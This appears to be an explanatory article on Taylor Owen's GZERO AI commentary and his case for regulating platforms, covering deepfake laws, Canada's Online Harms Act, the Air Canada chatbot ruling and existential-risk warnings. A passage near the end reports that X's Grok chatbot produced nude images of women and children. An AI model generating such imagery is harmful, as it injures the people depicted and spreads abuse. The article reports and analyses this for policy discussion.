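# Taylor Owen's GZERO AI commentary on AI, platforms and public policy

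## Taylor Owen, the GZERO AI series and his work on platform governance

Taylor Owen is a Canadian scholar of media, technology and public policy at McGill University in Montreal. From October 2023 to November 2024, he also made videos about artificial intelligence for GZERO AI, a series from the American outlet GZERO Media. In each video, he explained a piece of AI news in a few minutes and often said what governments should do about it. Much of that advice draws on an argument he made in 2019 about how democracies should regulate companies like Facebook and Google.

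Owen holds the Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications at McGill, where he teaches at the Max Bell School of Public Policy and founded and directs the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. According to GZERO Media's *Taylor Owen*, he came to McGill from the University of British Columbia and was previously research director at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. His doctorate is from Oxford. In 2025 the Canadian government brought him in to advise on its AI strategy.

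Owen was also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, when he developed the ideas discussed below. He sat on its board until 2019 and hosted *Big Tech*, a podcast that CIGI presented with The Logic, a Canadian business publication. It is unclear whether he is still a fellow. GZERO's biography lists the fellowship, as does the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Taylor Owen*, but the latter is old enough to announce a book for 2021. The Public Policy Forum's *Taylor Owen*, which is recent enough to mention his current podcast, leaves CIGI out, but a short biography could omit a current fellowship.

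Owen has hosted his current podcast, *Machines Like Us*, for the Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, since the spring of 2024. McGill University's *Machine Like Us Podcast Series* (2024) describes a conversation every other Tuesday with entrepreneurs, lawmakers and scholars. From May 2024, many of the GZERO AI videos drew on the podcast.

### The series

GZERO Media is an affiliate of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded both and presents the outlet's main programme, *GZERO World*, on US public television. GZERO AI began as a weekly newsletter. In *GZERO AI launches October 31st*, GZERO Media promised readers a data column by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar and video columns by Owen and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University. Owen's first video is dated 30 October 2023, a day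 before the newsletter's launch. GZERO called the videos weekly, but by spring 2024 they came out closer to once a fortnight.

Owen and Schaake worked separately, each alone on camera. The series page, GZERO Media's *GZERO AI Video*, mixes their episodes together and names no host, which makes it easy to credit Owen with Schaake's work. The videos on the UK's AI Safety Summit, on democracy in 2024 and on open and closed models, for example, are all Schaake's. These are Owen's:

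| Date | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | AI in the war between Israel and Hamas |
| 14 November 2023 | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf |
| 28 November 2023 | The boardroom fight over Sam Altman at OpenAI |
| 12 December 2023 | Children's toys that run on AI |
| 9 January 2024 | Taiwan's election and the future of AI |
| 23 January 2024 | ChatGPT at universities |
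| 6 February 2024 | Deepfakes (false but realistic AI images) of Taylor Swift |
| 20 February 2024 | Who answers for an AI system's mistakes |
| 5 March 2024 | Canada's Online Harms Act |
| About May 2024 | AI companions and loneliness |
| 21 May 2024 | Neurotechnology |
| 4 June 2024 | AI in medicine |
| 18 June 2024 | How AI companies gather their data |
| About July 2024 | AI and art |
| About July 2024 | AI and the stock market |
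| Autumn 2024 | Yoshua Bengio's warnings about existential risk |
| November 2024 | What a second Trump presidency means for AI |

The approximate dates for loneliness, art and the stock market come from matching the videos to podcast episodes on the same subjects.

Several of the videos are more about daily life than law. *New AI toys spark privacy concerns for kids* (Owen, 2023) looks at Moxie, a $1,500 robot that records what a child tells it, analyses the conversation with OpenAI's technology and answers. Its maker, Embodied, said that it did not store the recordings but did keep data about the child's facial expressions. It also said that parents were responsible for making sure their children gave no personal information away. Owen thought this was unlikely to work with a toy whose purpose is to be a child's best friend. He worried more about what happens to children who learn to socialise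 with robots instead of other children. The only evidence of benefit he cited, which he presented as the company's claim, was that 71% of the children who used Moxie improved their social skills.

In his video on universities, Owen mostly admitted that he was unsure how to handle generative AI (systems that produce text and images on request) in his digital policy class, which he was about to teach for the first time since the technology arrived. In *Will AI further divide us or help build meaningful connections?*, he discussed loneliness and left open whether companion apps such as Replika would give people more human connection or less.

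GZERO Media summarises the others. Neurotechnology, such as the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has great potential and needs a discussion about regulation. AI might give overworked doctors more time to talk to their patients. After a conversation with the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, Owen wondered whether AI would be a production tool for artists, like Auto-Tune or Photoshop, or would by itself make art that moves people. He thought its art so far lacked cultural depth. He also reported some researchers' prediction that people would one day be 1,000 times wealthier, and asked whether the stock market boom was a bubble.

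By then the videos had become, in part, short companions to the podcast. According to the dates in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Machines Like Us*, episodes on the brain, health care and the real-world cost of AI came out on the same days as the videos on neurotechnology, medicine and data. The videos last only a few minutes, which leaves little time to defend a policy, so viewers mostly got the conclusion and have to find the reasoning elsewhere.

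In the first video, Owen was asked to explain AI's part in the war between Israel and Hamas. He said that it was doing real harm through social media feeds, whose ranking algorithms too often fuel anger. He then complained that calls to rein in social media were giving way to "opaque and ill-defined notions of AI governance". So he opened a series about AI by telling viewers to keep watching Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, because he had thought for years that the platforms were the main problem.

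### What he thinks is wrong with platforms

In this field, a platform is an online service that hosts, organises and circulates what its users post, without having made most of it. The Social Science Research Council uses a similar definition, which covers Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. "Platform governance" can mean either the rules that companies impose on their users or the rules that the public imposes on the companies. The political scientist Robert Gorwa is interested in how the two interact. In *What is platform governance?* (2019), he describes platforms as governing their users while outside political forces try to shape how they do it. Owen nearly always uses the term to mean the rules that the public imposes on companies.

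Liability protection is a legal rule that stops people from suing a platform over what its users post. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 generally gives platforms this protection, whereas a newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be sued over it. Chatham House's *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* (2024) calls American reluctance to regulate a defining feature of the platforms' growth, since it let them set their own rules and take minimal legal responsibility for what users said or did. The report adds that tension followed as the same companies spread to countries with other traditions.

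In 2019, Owen made his case against this arrangement in testimony in Ottawa in May, in the introduction to an essay series he edited for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in October, and in a CIGI paper in November. The introduction, in *Models for Platform Governance*, has the fullest diagnosis. For two decades, he writes, governments assumed that digital technology was good for democracy and left it alone. Russian interference in the 2016 US election ended that mood, but he treats the election as only a trigger. He thinks the deeper cause is that governments let private companies take over the places where public debate happens. He compares platforms to shopping malls, where anyone can walk in but the owner manages the place for profit.

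The underlying economic idea is the externality, a cost that a business creates and other people bear. Owen sorts these costs into social, economic and democratic ones. The social costs include misinformation, polarisation and the mental health effects of products designed to be addictive. The economic costs come from monopoly, since a company with billions of users and control over their data can keep rivals out. The democratic costs are the loss of the reliable information that voters need and threats to elections. In *The Case for Platform Governance*, Owen (2019) also calls the spread of digital technology "tremendously empowering" and credits it with real social progress.

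### Why he rejects self-regulation

Owen argued against the idea that platforms could fix these harms themselves when he spoke on 27 May 2019 to the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a group of parliamentarians from several countries. In *Remarks by Taylor Owen*, Owen (2019) compared the situation with the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Shareholders in the platform companies expect growth, which comes from the existing revenue model, and that model is part of the problem. A company that seriously reformed itself would cut into its own income.

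The argument depends on a second claim, that the trouble is "not one of bad actors but one of structure". If Russian agents and trolls were the whole problem, a platform could remove them and lose nothing, and self-regulation might be enough. Owen treats disinformation, hate speech and privacy breaches as symptoms of how platforms are designed. Platforms that depend on attention reward posts that spread and provoke over reliable ones. Advertising gives them a reason to collect as much personal data as possible and use it to influence behaviour, a business model he calls surveillance capitalism. (Shoshana Zuboff, who made that term famous, was a witness at the same session.) Private group messaging lets incitement spread unseen, and services built for the whole world come to depend on automated moderation, which is imperfect.

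Owen's spoken remarks went a little further than his prepared text. He wrote that governments have a duty to act if they decide that this structure does harm. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he added that he believed it does. He also proposed suspending the market in finely targeted online advertising "in many cases", rather than "in some cases" as he had written.

Owen's argument rests on incentives, and the speech gives no example of a voluntary scheme that failed. The argument proves slightly less than he takes from it, because companies do sometimes give up revenue when advertisers or users threaten to leave. But the incentives do support the claim he needs, which is that companies will not volunteer to redesign what makes them money, rather than the broader claim that self-regulation always fails.

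### Content, data and competition

Owen's alternative has three parts. He wants governments to pursue them together because he thinks fixing one while ignoring the others leaves the structure in place.

Content policy covers what circulates on platforms, what their software amplifies and what is legal. Owen's most concrete measure in this area is transparency in political and commercial "microtargeting", which means showing an advertisement only to narrow groups that the advertiser selects using data about them. Data policy would give people more rights over how companies use, move and profit from information about them. He proposes stronger privacy laws and regulators who can punish abuse. Competition policy is meant to keep markets open, and he would let authorities block or undo acquisitions and separate ownership of a platform from development of the products that run on it.

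Owen also says that each policy needs the right level of government. In his view, speech rules have to be national, while rules on targeted advertising need several countries to act together so that their combined markets are too large for a company to ignore. Standards for AI need even closer collaboration so that they apply uniformly. He doubts that any country can change the platforms alone, and US trade pressure against other countries' digital laws has since made this concern more pressing.

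He then rates fourteen policies by "regulatory risk", which for him goes together with how complex an issue is and how little agreement there is about it:

| Risk | Policies |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Ad transparency, civic journalism, research, digital literacy, fair taxation |
| Moderate | Identifying bots, cyber security against misinformation, modernised antitrust, limits on mergers, data portability and interoperability |
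| High | Content moderation, liability, algorithmic accountability, data rights |

The ratings raise some doubt about Owen's claim, made in the testimony and again in the introduction, that governments could adopt a list of sensible measures at once. He says that only a lack of political will has stopped them. The list includes new data rights and the power to undo acquisitions, but his table puts data rights in the highest category of risk, and antitrust and mergers in the middle one. He does say that the table is not definitive. If it is right, though, a good part of the list is hard to adopt, and governments that hesitated may have had better reasons than a lack of will.

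Content moderation, liability and algorithmic accountability, all in the bottom row, also came up repeatedly in Owen's AI videos. He had already raised these subjects at the end of his testimony, in three questions he could not answer: how to regulate harmful speech, who should be liable for content, and how to bring opaque AI systems under the law.

### The free-expression objection

Pierre François Docquir raises a serious objection to the agenda in the same essay series, a few pages after Owen's introduction. Writing about a proposal from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, Docquir agrees that platforms have too much unaccountable control over what people see, but thinks that laws imposing moderation duties can make things worse. Docquir's example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which makes companies apply criminal law to users' posts under short deadlines and the threat of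 very heavy fines. Companies therefore have much more reason to delete a doubtful post than to keep it, and users whose lawful posts are deleted have little or no remedy.

Docquir proposes a social media council, an independent body that would hear complaints and judge them by international human rights standards. Platforms would join voluntarily and promise to follow its decisions in good faith.

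Owen has a partial answer. He treats speech regulation as difficult. He rates content moderation as high risk, wants it under national control, and says that it needs "substantive policy innovation". He also shares the dislike of private censorship, and complained in Ottawa that governments had "largely outsourced" to platforms both applying national law and making the difficult trade-offs between free speech and harm. His point about incentives weakens the case for the council, which would depend on the good faith of companies that, if he is right, profit from the problem.

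Owen says that elected governments should make the hard decisions, but he does not show how to write a law that catches incitement without also encouraging the removal of lawful speech. An elected government also wrote the German law. His diagnosis suggests a more promising answer, because if design is the cause, a law can regulate the design and leave individual posts alone. In 2019 he had no bill that applied this principle. The Canadian government attempted one with the Online Harms Act, which it introduced in 2024.

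Another worry is that global governance would override legitimate national differences about speech. Haggart (2019), in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, argues that international efforts should aim to let separate, democratically accountable national systems work together without any of them dominating the rest. Owen already concedes most of this, at least on speech, where he prefers national rules.

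### From the 2019 essays to the 2026 book

Owen kept developing the agenda after 2019. The introduction had compared the task to writing the economic rules of the post-war world. In April 2020, Owen and Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president, took up that comparison in a commentary, "A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods" (listed in Project Syndicate's *Taylor Owen*). Owen and the historian Heidi Tworek later applied the framework to Canada. Their *About the Series* presents bills on streaming, news, AI and competition as parts of one platform governance agenda, although the government had drafted them separately.

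The latest version appears in *Global Platform Governance* (Owen, Nyabola and Tworek, 2026), a book that Bloomsbury scheduled for September 2026. It keeps content, data and competition and adds a fourth topic, infrastructure, which includes 5G networks, cloud computing and internet-connected devices. This widens the scope considerably, because a country can have excellent rules about content and still depend on foreign companies for the computers that run its public services. The book, subtitled *Regulating Big Tech beyond the Trans-Atlantic*, also goes beyond the usual debate between the United States and the European Union and argues for taking other regions' approaches seriously.

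The book's ideas seem to have grown out of the CIGI work. Three of its four topics are the same as in 2019, and both of Owen's co-editors, Tworek and the Kenyan political analyst Nanjala Nyabola, wrote essays for the CIGI series. There is less evidence of an institutional link. The publisher's description says the University of British Columbia and McGill paid for open access and does not mention CIGI.

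## Deepfakes and misinformation: regulating the platforms that spread them

In late January 2024, pornographic deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Within two weeks, both GZERO AI columnists had made videos about them. In his, on 6 February, Owen argued that the law should bind the platforms that spread deepfakes as well as the people who make them. The argument applied his 2019 view of platform design to AI.

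### The Taylor Swift case

In *Taylor Swift AI images & the rise of the deepfakes problem*, Owen (2024) reasons roughly as follows:

1. People have been able to make fakes like these for a long time, so the ability to make them is not the main problem.
2. The real harm comes from showing them to a very large number of people.
3. Platforms do part of that work themselves, because their software promotes some posts over others.
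4. The law should therefore regulate platforms, and not only the AI or the people who use it.

As evidence, Owen cited one of the fakes, which drew 45 million views and stayed up for 17 hours before the company removed it. He also noted that the platform promoted #TaylorSwiftAI as a trending topic, so its software was sending people towards the images.

The first step in Owen's argument is the weakest. If fakes are not the main problem because they were not new in 2024, then neither is distribution, because Twitter and its trending topics were not new either. The change was that fakes had become easier to make. A better reason to start with platforms is that only a few companies can show a deepfake to 45 million people, while anyone can now make one. Owen does not say this in the video, but it leads to the same conclusion.

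The second step depends on the victim. In *Will Taylor Swift's AI deepfake problems prompt Congress to act?*, Schaake (2024) asked viewers to imagine a teenager whose classmates are passing around a pornographic fake of her. The image can do her terrible harm even if only a few dozen people see it, and a recommendation algorithm may never promote it. Owen's argument therefore applies much better to a celebrity than to her.

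As for the third step, the trending topic shows that the platform amplified the images, but not how many of the 45 million views came from amplification rather than from users searching and sharing. This matters because Owen suggested that platforms might lose their liability protection for content that their algorithms amplify, or possibly for content that AI creates. Only the first suggestion follows from his argument, because a fake made by hand in Photoshop would do the same damage once a platform promoted it, and an AI image that nobody sees would do much less.

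### What Congress did

Schaake hoped that Swift and her fans would move Congress to pass a law, which few others had managed to do. Owen said he would not hold his breath and told viewers to look to Europe, the UK, Australia and Canada instead.

Schaake turned out to be closer on this. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became US law on 19 May 2025 with strong support from both parties. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.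 It is unclear how much Swift's case influenced the law. The FTC's chairman credited First Lady Melania Trump, who had campaigned for it.

Owen was wrong about Congress, but the law it passed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is closer to his argument than the two bills he had mentioned. By his description, one bill would let victims sue the people who create deepfakes and the other would make those creators criminally liable. The Act punishes publication and puts a duty on platforms.

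The Act would have done little about the Swift images, though. The fake with 45 million views came down after 17 hours, and the Act allows 48 hours from a valid request, so Twitter could have complied without acting any faster. A removal deadline limits how long an image stays up, but it comes too late to prevent any harm that comes from a platform promoting the image in its first few hours.

The DEFIANCE Act is one of two other bills that would go further. It passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported in November that it had stalled in the House. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the current version would let victims sue people who make or knowingly share a sexually explicit deepfake, with damages of $150,000 or more.

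The NO FAKES Act is closest to Owen's suggestion about AI-made content. It would create a federal right over AI copies of a person's voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for copies instead of waiting for complaints. Manfredi (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, reported that the committee approved the bill that month. Penalties this large would give platforms a strong reason to delete any doubtful content, including parody, which was Docquir's complaint about the German law.

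### The Online Harms Act

Owen found a better model in Canada, his home country, where the government introduced the Online Harms Act as part of Bill C-63 on 26 February 2024. A week later, he told viewers that the act offered a way to start regulating AI through the older technology that spreads what AI produces. He thought this might be wiser than starting with existential risk.

He described four of its provisions, three of them in that video and the fourth on 28 March. The text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) supports most of what he said:

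| Owen's description | The bill's text |
| --- | --- |
| Platforms must reduce the risk of exposure to seven kinds of harmful content | Correct. The seven are intimate images shared without consent, sexual content that victimises children, content that pushes children to harm themselves, bullying of children, hatred, incitement to violence, and incitement to violent extremism or terrorism |
| The duty is to make the product less risky, not to take down every bad post | Correct. Section 55 asks for "adequate" measures and does not require any that would limit users' expression unreasonably |
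| Platforms must take down an intimate image within 24 hours if someone flags it as non-consensual, even if AI made it | Mostly correct. The definition names deepfakes, but platforms could dismiss frivolous or bad-faith flags. The rule also covered sexual content that victimises children |
| Platforms must clearly identify AI or bot content | Wrong as a general statement. Section 60 covered only some harmful content that bots had spread |

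Section 55 is the part that could have made a difference in a case like Swift's. A new Digital Safety Commission would have judged whether a platform's measures were adequate, taking into account how well they worked and the platform's size and resources. It could have asked why a trending list was promoting pornographic deepfakes, even if the company later removed them on time. The section does not mention algorithms, so a lot would have depended on the Commission.

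This is also a reasonable answer to the free-expression objection that Owen left open in 2019. Most of the bill regulated the service rather than individual posts. Its removal rule covered only two of the seven kinds of content, and the person who posted an image could contest the decision and ask for another review. Some pressure to over-delete would have remained, since a company unsure what "adequate" meant could remove more to be safe.

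The bill had two gaps that Owen did not mention. It excluded private messaging, where Schaake's teenager might well need help. Its seven categories of harmful content also did not include false information, so a convincing fake of a politician would have counted as harmful only if it fell under one of them, for example by inciting violence. Owen had begun his Swift video with the American election, but the law he recommended would have done little about election fakes.

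### "Deepfakification" and labels

By late March, Owen thought that individual deepfakes were a smaller problem than the "deepfakification" of the whole internet, and of social media feeds in particular, which he warned about in *Social media's AI wave* (Owen, 2024). He said that feeds began with posts from friends, then added posts that an algorithm predicted the user might like, and then filled with clickbait written to exploit those algorithms. Now, he said, AI was making the content as well. The platforms were still choosing whatever held people's attention, as they always had, and AI might be better at producing it.

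Owen's main example was Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer with more than 2.5 million followers on TikTok. Judging by the comments, many of them did not know she was artificial. He also mentioned a Barcelona modelling agency that had tired of human models' egos and schedules and created an artificial model, which earned it up to €10,000 a month.

These are anecdotes, and Owen gave no figure for how much of a typical feed AI produces. Research by DiResta and Goldstein offers some support for the trend, describing Facebook pages that mass-produce AI images to attract followers and make money. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They ran a detector over images from election-related posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit during one week in April 2025 and found that 5.9% were AI-made, a noticeable share but far from a majority.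 The share was 2.2% on Bluesky and 7.9% on X. The sample did not include Facebook or Instagram, the feeds Owen said AI was flooding.

Owen's remedy was to label AI content. TikTok already required users to do this and Meta had promised to flag such content, but he said neither company had found a reliable way to do it. He argued that governments could make them label it, and cited the Online Harms Act as proof.

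Owen misdescribed the bill here. Section 60 would have required a platform to label a post only if the post was harmful as the bill defined it, a computer program had repeatedly spread it, and this had made it more prominent. Lil Miquela would not have needed a label, because she is not harmful in that sense. Neither would an AI image that a person posted once. A hateful message written by a human would have needed one if bots had pushed it up the feed. The section addressed fake popularity and would have done almost nothing about deepfakification. The mistake is easy to make from a summary. Tech Policy Press' *An Overview of Canada's Online Harms Act*, for instance, summarizes the duty as "label automated communication".

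A broader duty would also be technically difficult, because platforms would have to find undeclared AI content. The detector that Livernoche and colleagues built caught 77.9% of the fakes in their test and correctly identified 99.2% of the real images. At those rates, if 50,000 of a million images were fake, it would miss about 11,000 fakes and wrongly label about 7,600 real images. Labels might still be worth having, but users could not assume that an unlabelled image was real.

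None of the provisions in the Canadian bill Owen recommended took effect. The Parliament of Canada's *C-63* records no progress beyond second reading, when members debate a bill's general principle. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament in January 2025. Lau (2025) notes in *Canada's Online Harms Bill is Dead (Again)* that this was the Liberals' second failed attempt at such a law. But the United States, where Owen expected nothing, now has a deepfake law in force. The Canadian government says it still intends to deal with online harms.

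### When the platform makes the images

Owen's argument assumes that somebody makes a fake and a platform then spreads it. Grok, the chatbot built into X, does not fit this assumption because people can use its X account to both create and share images. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, describes extensive use of Grok to produce nude images of women and children.

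Governments reacted quickly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). The European Commission followed on 26 January. Reuters (2026) reported temporary bans on Grok in Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia.

The British and European investigations support Owen. Both regulators used laws written for platforms, without having to wait for a law about AI. The Commission relied on the duty to assess and reduce risk in the EU's Digital Services Act, which resembles section 55 of the Canadian bill. Ofcom can also impose serious penalties, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. By September, Ofcom (2026) was warning platforms that they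 had only weeks left to put in place measures to stop illegal deepfakes from spreading. But these powers have been slow to produce a result. In October, nine months after opening the Grok investigation, Ofcom was still issuing updates on it.

But the case also undermines his claim that creation is not the main problem. Grok made it easy for anyone on X to produce such an image of a stranger, and one of X's first responses was to limit creation by letting only paying subscribers make images through the Grok account. That was apparently not enough, since IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit fakes were still there.

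Platform law also covered Grok partly because Grok was built into a platform. Bill C-63 applied to services whose primary purpose is to let users communicate and share content with each other. X clearly qualifies, but a separate app that makes an image and hands it to one person probably would not. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar limit, because its removal duty applies to services that provide a forum for user-generated content. Owen's approach therefore also needs a duty on companies that offer image generators to prevent this use of them. In February 2024 he said that the law should cover platforms and "not just the AI", which leaves room for such a duty, but in the Online Harms Act video a month later he played down the need to regulate creation.

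X also did not behave as Owen had expected. In the Swift video, he said Twitter was about to rebuild its moderation team because it feared losing its biggest advertisers, and he told viewers to watch how the platforms responded. Two years later, X had its own tool that produced the same kind of image. This outcome fit his 2019 argument against relying on self-regulation better than it fit his prediction in the video.

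### Did deepfakes disrupt the elections?

Owen also predicted in the Swift video that the "information ecosystem" around the 2024 US election would be "a mess". He gave four reasons: new AI capabilities, unregulated platforms, a flood of opaque campaign money and a candidate willing to fuel conspiracy theories. The prediction is hard to score because he did not say what would count as a mess, and only one of his four reasons was AI.

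He was probably right if he meant that a lot of AI content would circulate, but the evidence, though indirect, is against him if he meant that it would fool voters on a large scale. A University of British Columbia study, cited in CTV News' *Surprises and old patterns*, found that AI content had proliferated in recent elections but had not persuaded voters. Commentators had also predicted a wave of deepfakes in the 2020 presidential election, which, as the subtitle of *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections: what (did not) happen* (2021) indicates, did not come.

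The evidence from Canada's federal election of April 2025 is much better. Some of it comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group that monitored the campaign and has Owen as its principal investigator. The main conclusion of its report, *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025), is that nothing compromised the integrity or outcome of the vote. The report found that AI-made fake news and deepfakes circulated widely but judged their immediate effect to be low. This is more believable because Owen had been warning about the problem. The report also warns that the trend "could be catastrophic" for future elections, but its 2025 findings do little to support that forecast.

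Livernoche and colleagues, who do not include Owen, reached a similar conclusion. Deepfakes made up 7.9% of the images they collected from X but received only 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. If X's algorithm generally favoured deepfakes, they should have drawn a larger share of views. They drew so few partly because the accounts posting the most deepfakes tended to have few followers. Realistic fabrications that could pass for news photographs were rarer but drew more views than most other political fakes. Amplification may therefore matter mainly for the occasional image that spreads widely, as the Swift one did.

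The Observatory's best evidence for Owen's argument concerns Facebook ads, which Meta was paid to distribute. Throughout the campaign, scammers bought ads that imitated outlets such as the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, and used deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney to promote fake investments. The researchers found 100 Facebook pages running these ads and estimated that more than 100,000 Canadians saw the most popular one. Meta removed many of the ads, but more than a third of the pages were still up at the end of the campaign, and new pages reposted the same material within a day. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, but the rule was little help because fraudsters are unlikely to comply.

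The ads probably changed few votes. Of the people who said they had seen such fake news pages, 58% said they had spotted the deception immediately, and about three-quarters of 770 comments on the ads called them fake. Both figures probably overstate how well people detect fakes, because people who never notice a fake cannot report it. In any case, the intended harm was fraud, which was also missing from Bill C-63's seven categories.

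The platforms' decisions may have affected the campaign more than AI did. Meta was blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and had announced the end of its fact-checking programmes in January 2025. DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) cites an Observatory estimate that Canadians were seeing news about 11 million fewer times a day on the two services, and argues that hyper-partisan content filled the gap. This fits Owen's focus on platforms, but it complicates his case for regulating them, because Meta blocked the news in response to a Canadian law requiring large internet companies to pay publishers for it.

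## Who should answer for the harm AI does

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Less than a week later he was back, and all but one of the board's members were gone. In *The OpenAI-Sam Altman drama*, Owen (2023) said the affair gave him déjà vu, because he had spent 15 years studying social media and thought that societies had governed it badly. He drew three lessons for AI:

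- **Look at who holds power.** OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company inside it to raise money. Owen thought that profit had now beaten the nonprofit's mission. He added that Microsoft controlled the computers OpenAI relied on and had used this to come out on top.
- **Give citizens a say.** A technology needs public consent to succeed, and people can hardly feel secure when its own builders disagree about the consequences.
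- **Apply existing law first.** Governments should use copyright, online safety, privacy and competition law before getting "too bogged down" in large AI governance schemes.

Owen's account of the power struggle was partly guesswork. He admitted he did not know all the details, and the board had said publicly only that Altman had not been candid with it. His advice about existing law matters more for policy. It covers online safety, privacy and competition, which are close to the content, data and competition issues in his 2019 agenda, so he was proposing to govern AI largely with the laws he already wanted for platforms.

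Existing law has the advantage of already being in force when a new product arrives. Two weeks earlier, in his video on AI agents, Owen had warned that regulation was falling further behind AI development. OpenAI had just let users build their own chatbots, and he expected such tools to book travel, manage schedules and even triage patients. He noted that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed autonomous agents among its catastrophic risks. His own, more ordinary example was a medical chatbot with incorrect data that puts patients in the wrong order. Such a mistake could kill someone, but dealing with it would not necessarily require a new law. Hospitals already owe their patients reasonable care, and a court could ask whether relying on the chatbot was careless. Three months later, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a much smaller case on similar grounds.

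### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date. This was false, and the answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

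Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about $1,640 and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt then brought a small claim.

The legal ground in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada had three main defences:

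| Air Canada's argument | The tribunal's answer |
| --- | --- |
| It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot | The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website |
| Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page | Customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another |
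| Its contract terms ruled out the claim | It never produced the terms |

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher, because two of its sums are each off by $10.)

In *When AI makes mistakes, who can be held responsible?*, Owen (2024) saw the case as a hint about the future. He thought Tesla would likely be responsible if a self-driving car killed somebody, a newspaper if its AI defamed somebody, and a government if facial recognition led to a false arrest.

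Owen's account was a little more dramatic than the tribunal's decision supports. He said Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That was the tribunal's description of what the argument amounted to, and the airline never explained its reasoning. Owen also said that the chatbot "made up" the policy, which suggests generative AI. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so it may just have had a mistake in its script.

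The decision is also weak as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, but still treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially", but expected many similar cases. Air Canada's poor defence further weakens the precedent, because a company that had tested its chatbot, warned customers about errors and produced its contract might well win.

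So the case supports Owen best where a company offers a chatbot to its own customers and one of them relies on it. His newspaper example is also fairly strong, because newspapers already answer for what they publish. The other two are harder. After a Tesla crash, lawyers would argue about how much the driver was to blame and whether the car was defective. A claim for false arrest would depend on whether the police had good grounds apart from the software. The tribunal also did not consider whether a chatbot's developer, rather than the company using it, should pay.

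The case suggests that AI companies may be easier to hold liable than platforms, because liability protection covers what users post, and the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's own statement. If courts follow that reasoning, companies will struggle to claim that protection for what their chatbots tell people. But lawsuits only help people who notice the harm, can prove it and think it worth suing over. Moffatt had a screenshot and a clear loss, but a lonely teenager whom a chatbot gradually draws away from friends has neither, which is a reason to want a regulator as well.

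### Known harms or existential risk

Owen's views on where a regulator should start seem to conflict. In March 2024, he suggested that it might be wiser to begin with the harms of existing platforms than with existential risk. That autumn, he made a video about the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that today's AI depends on. Bengio had come to believe that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Owen called this "a real warning that I think we need to heed".

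According to Owen, Bengio argues that nobody knows how large the danger is, but the possible loss is so grave that governments should follow the precautionary principle and insist on great caution even if the chance is small. Bengio thinks that he and Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who shared the award, agree that the danger is possible and disagree only about how soon it might arrive and whether industry can contain it. The argument for caution is strongest for permanent harms, because a mistake that ends everything leaves no chance to learn from it.

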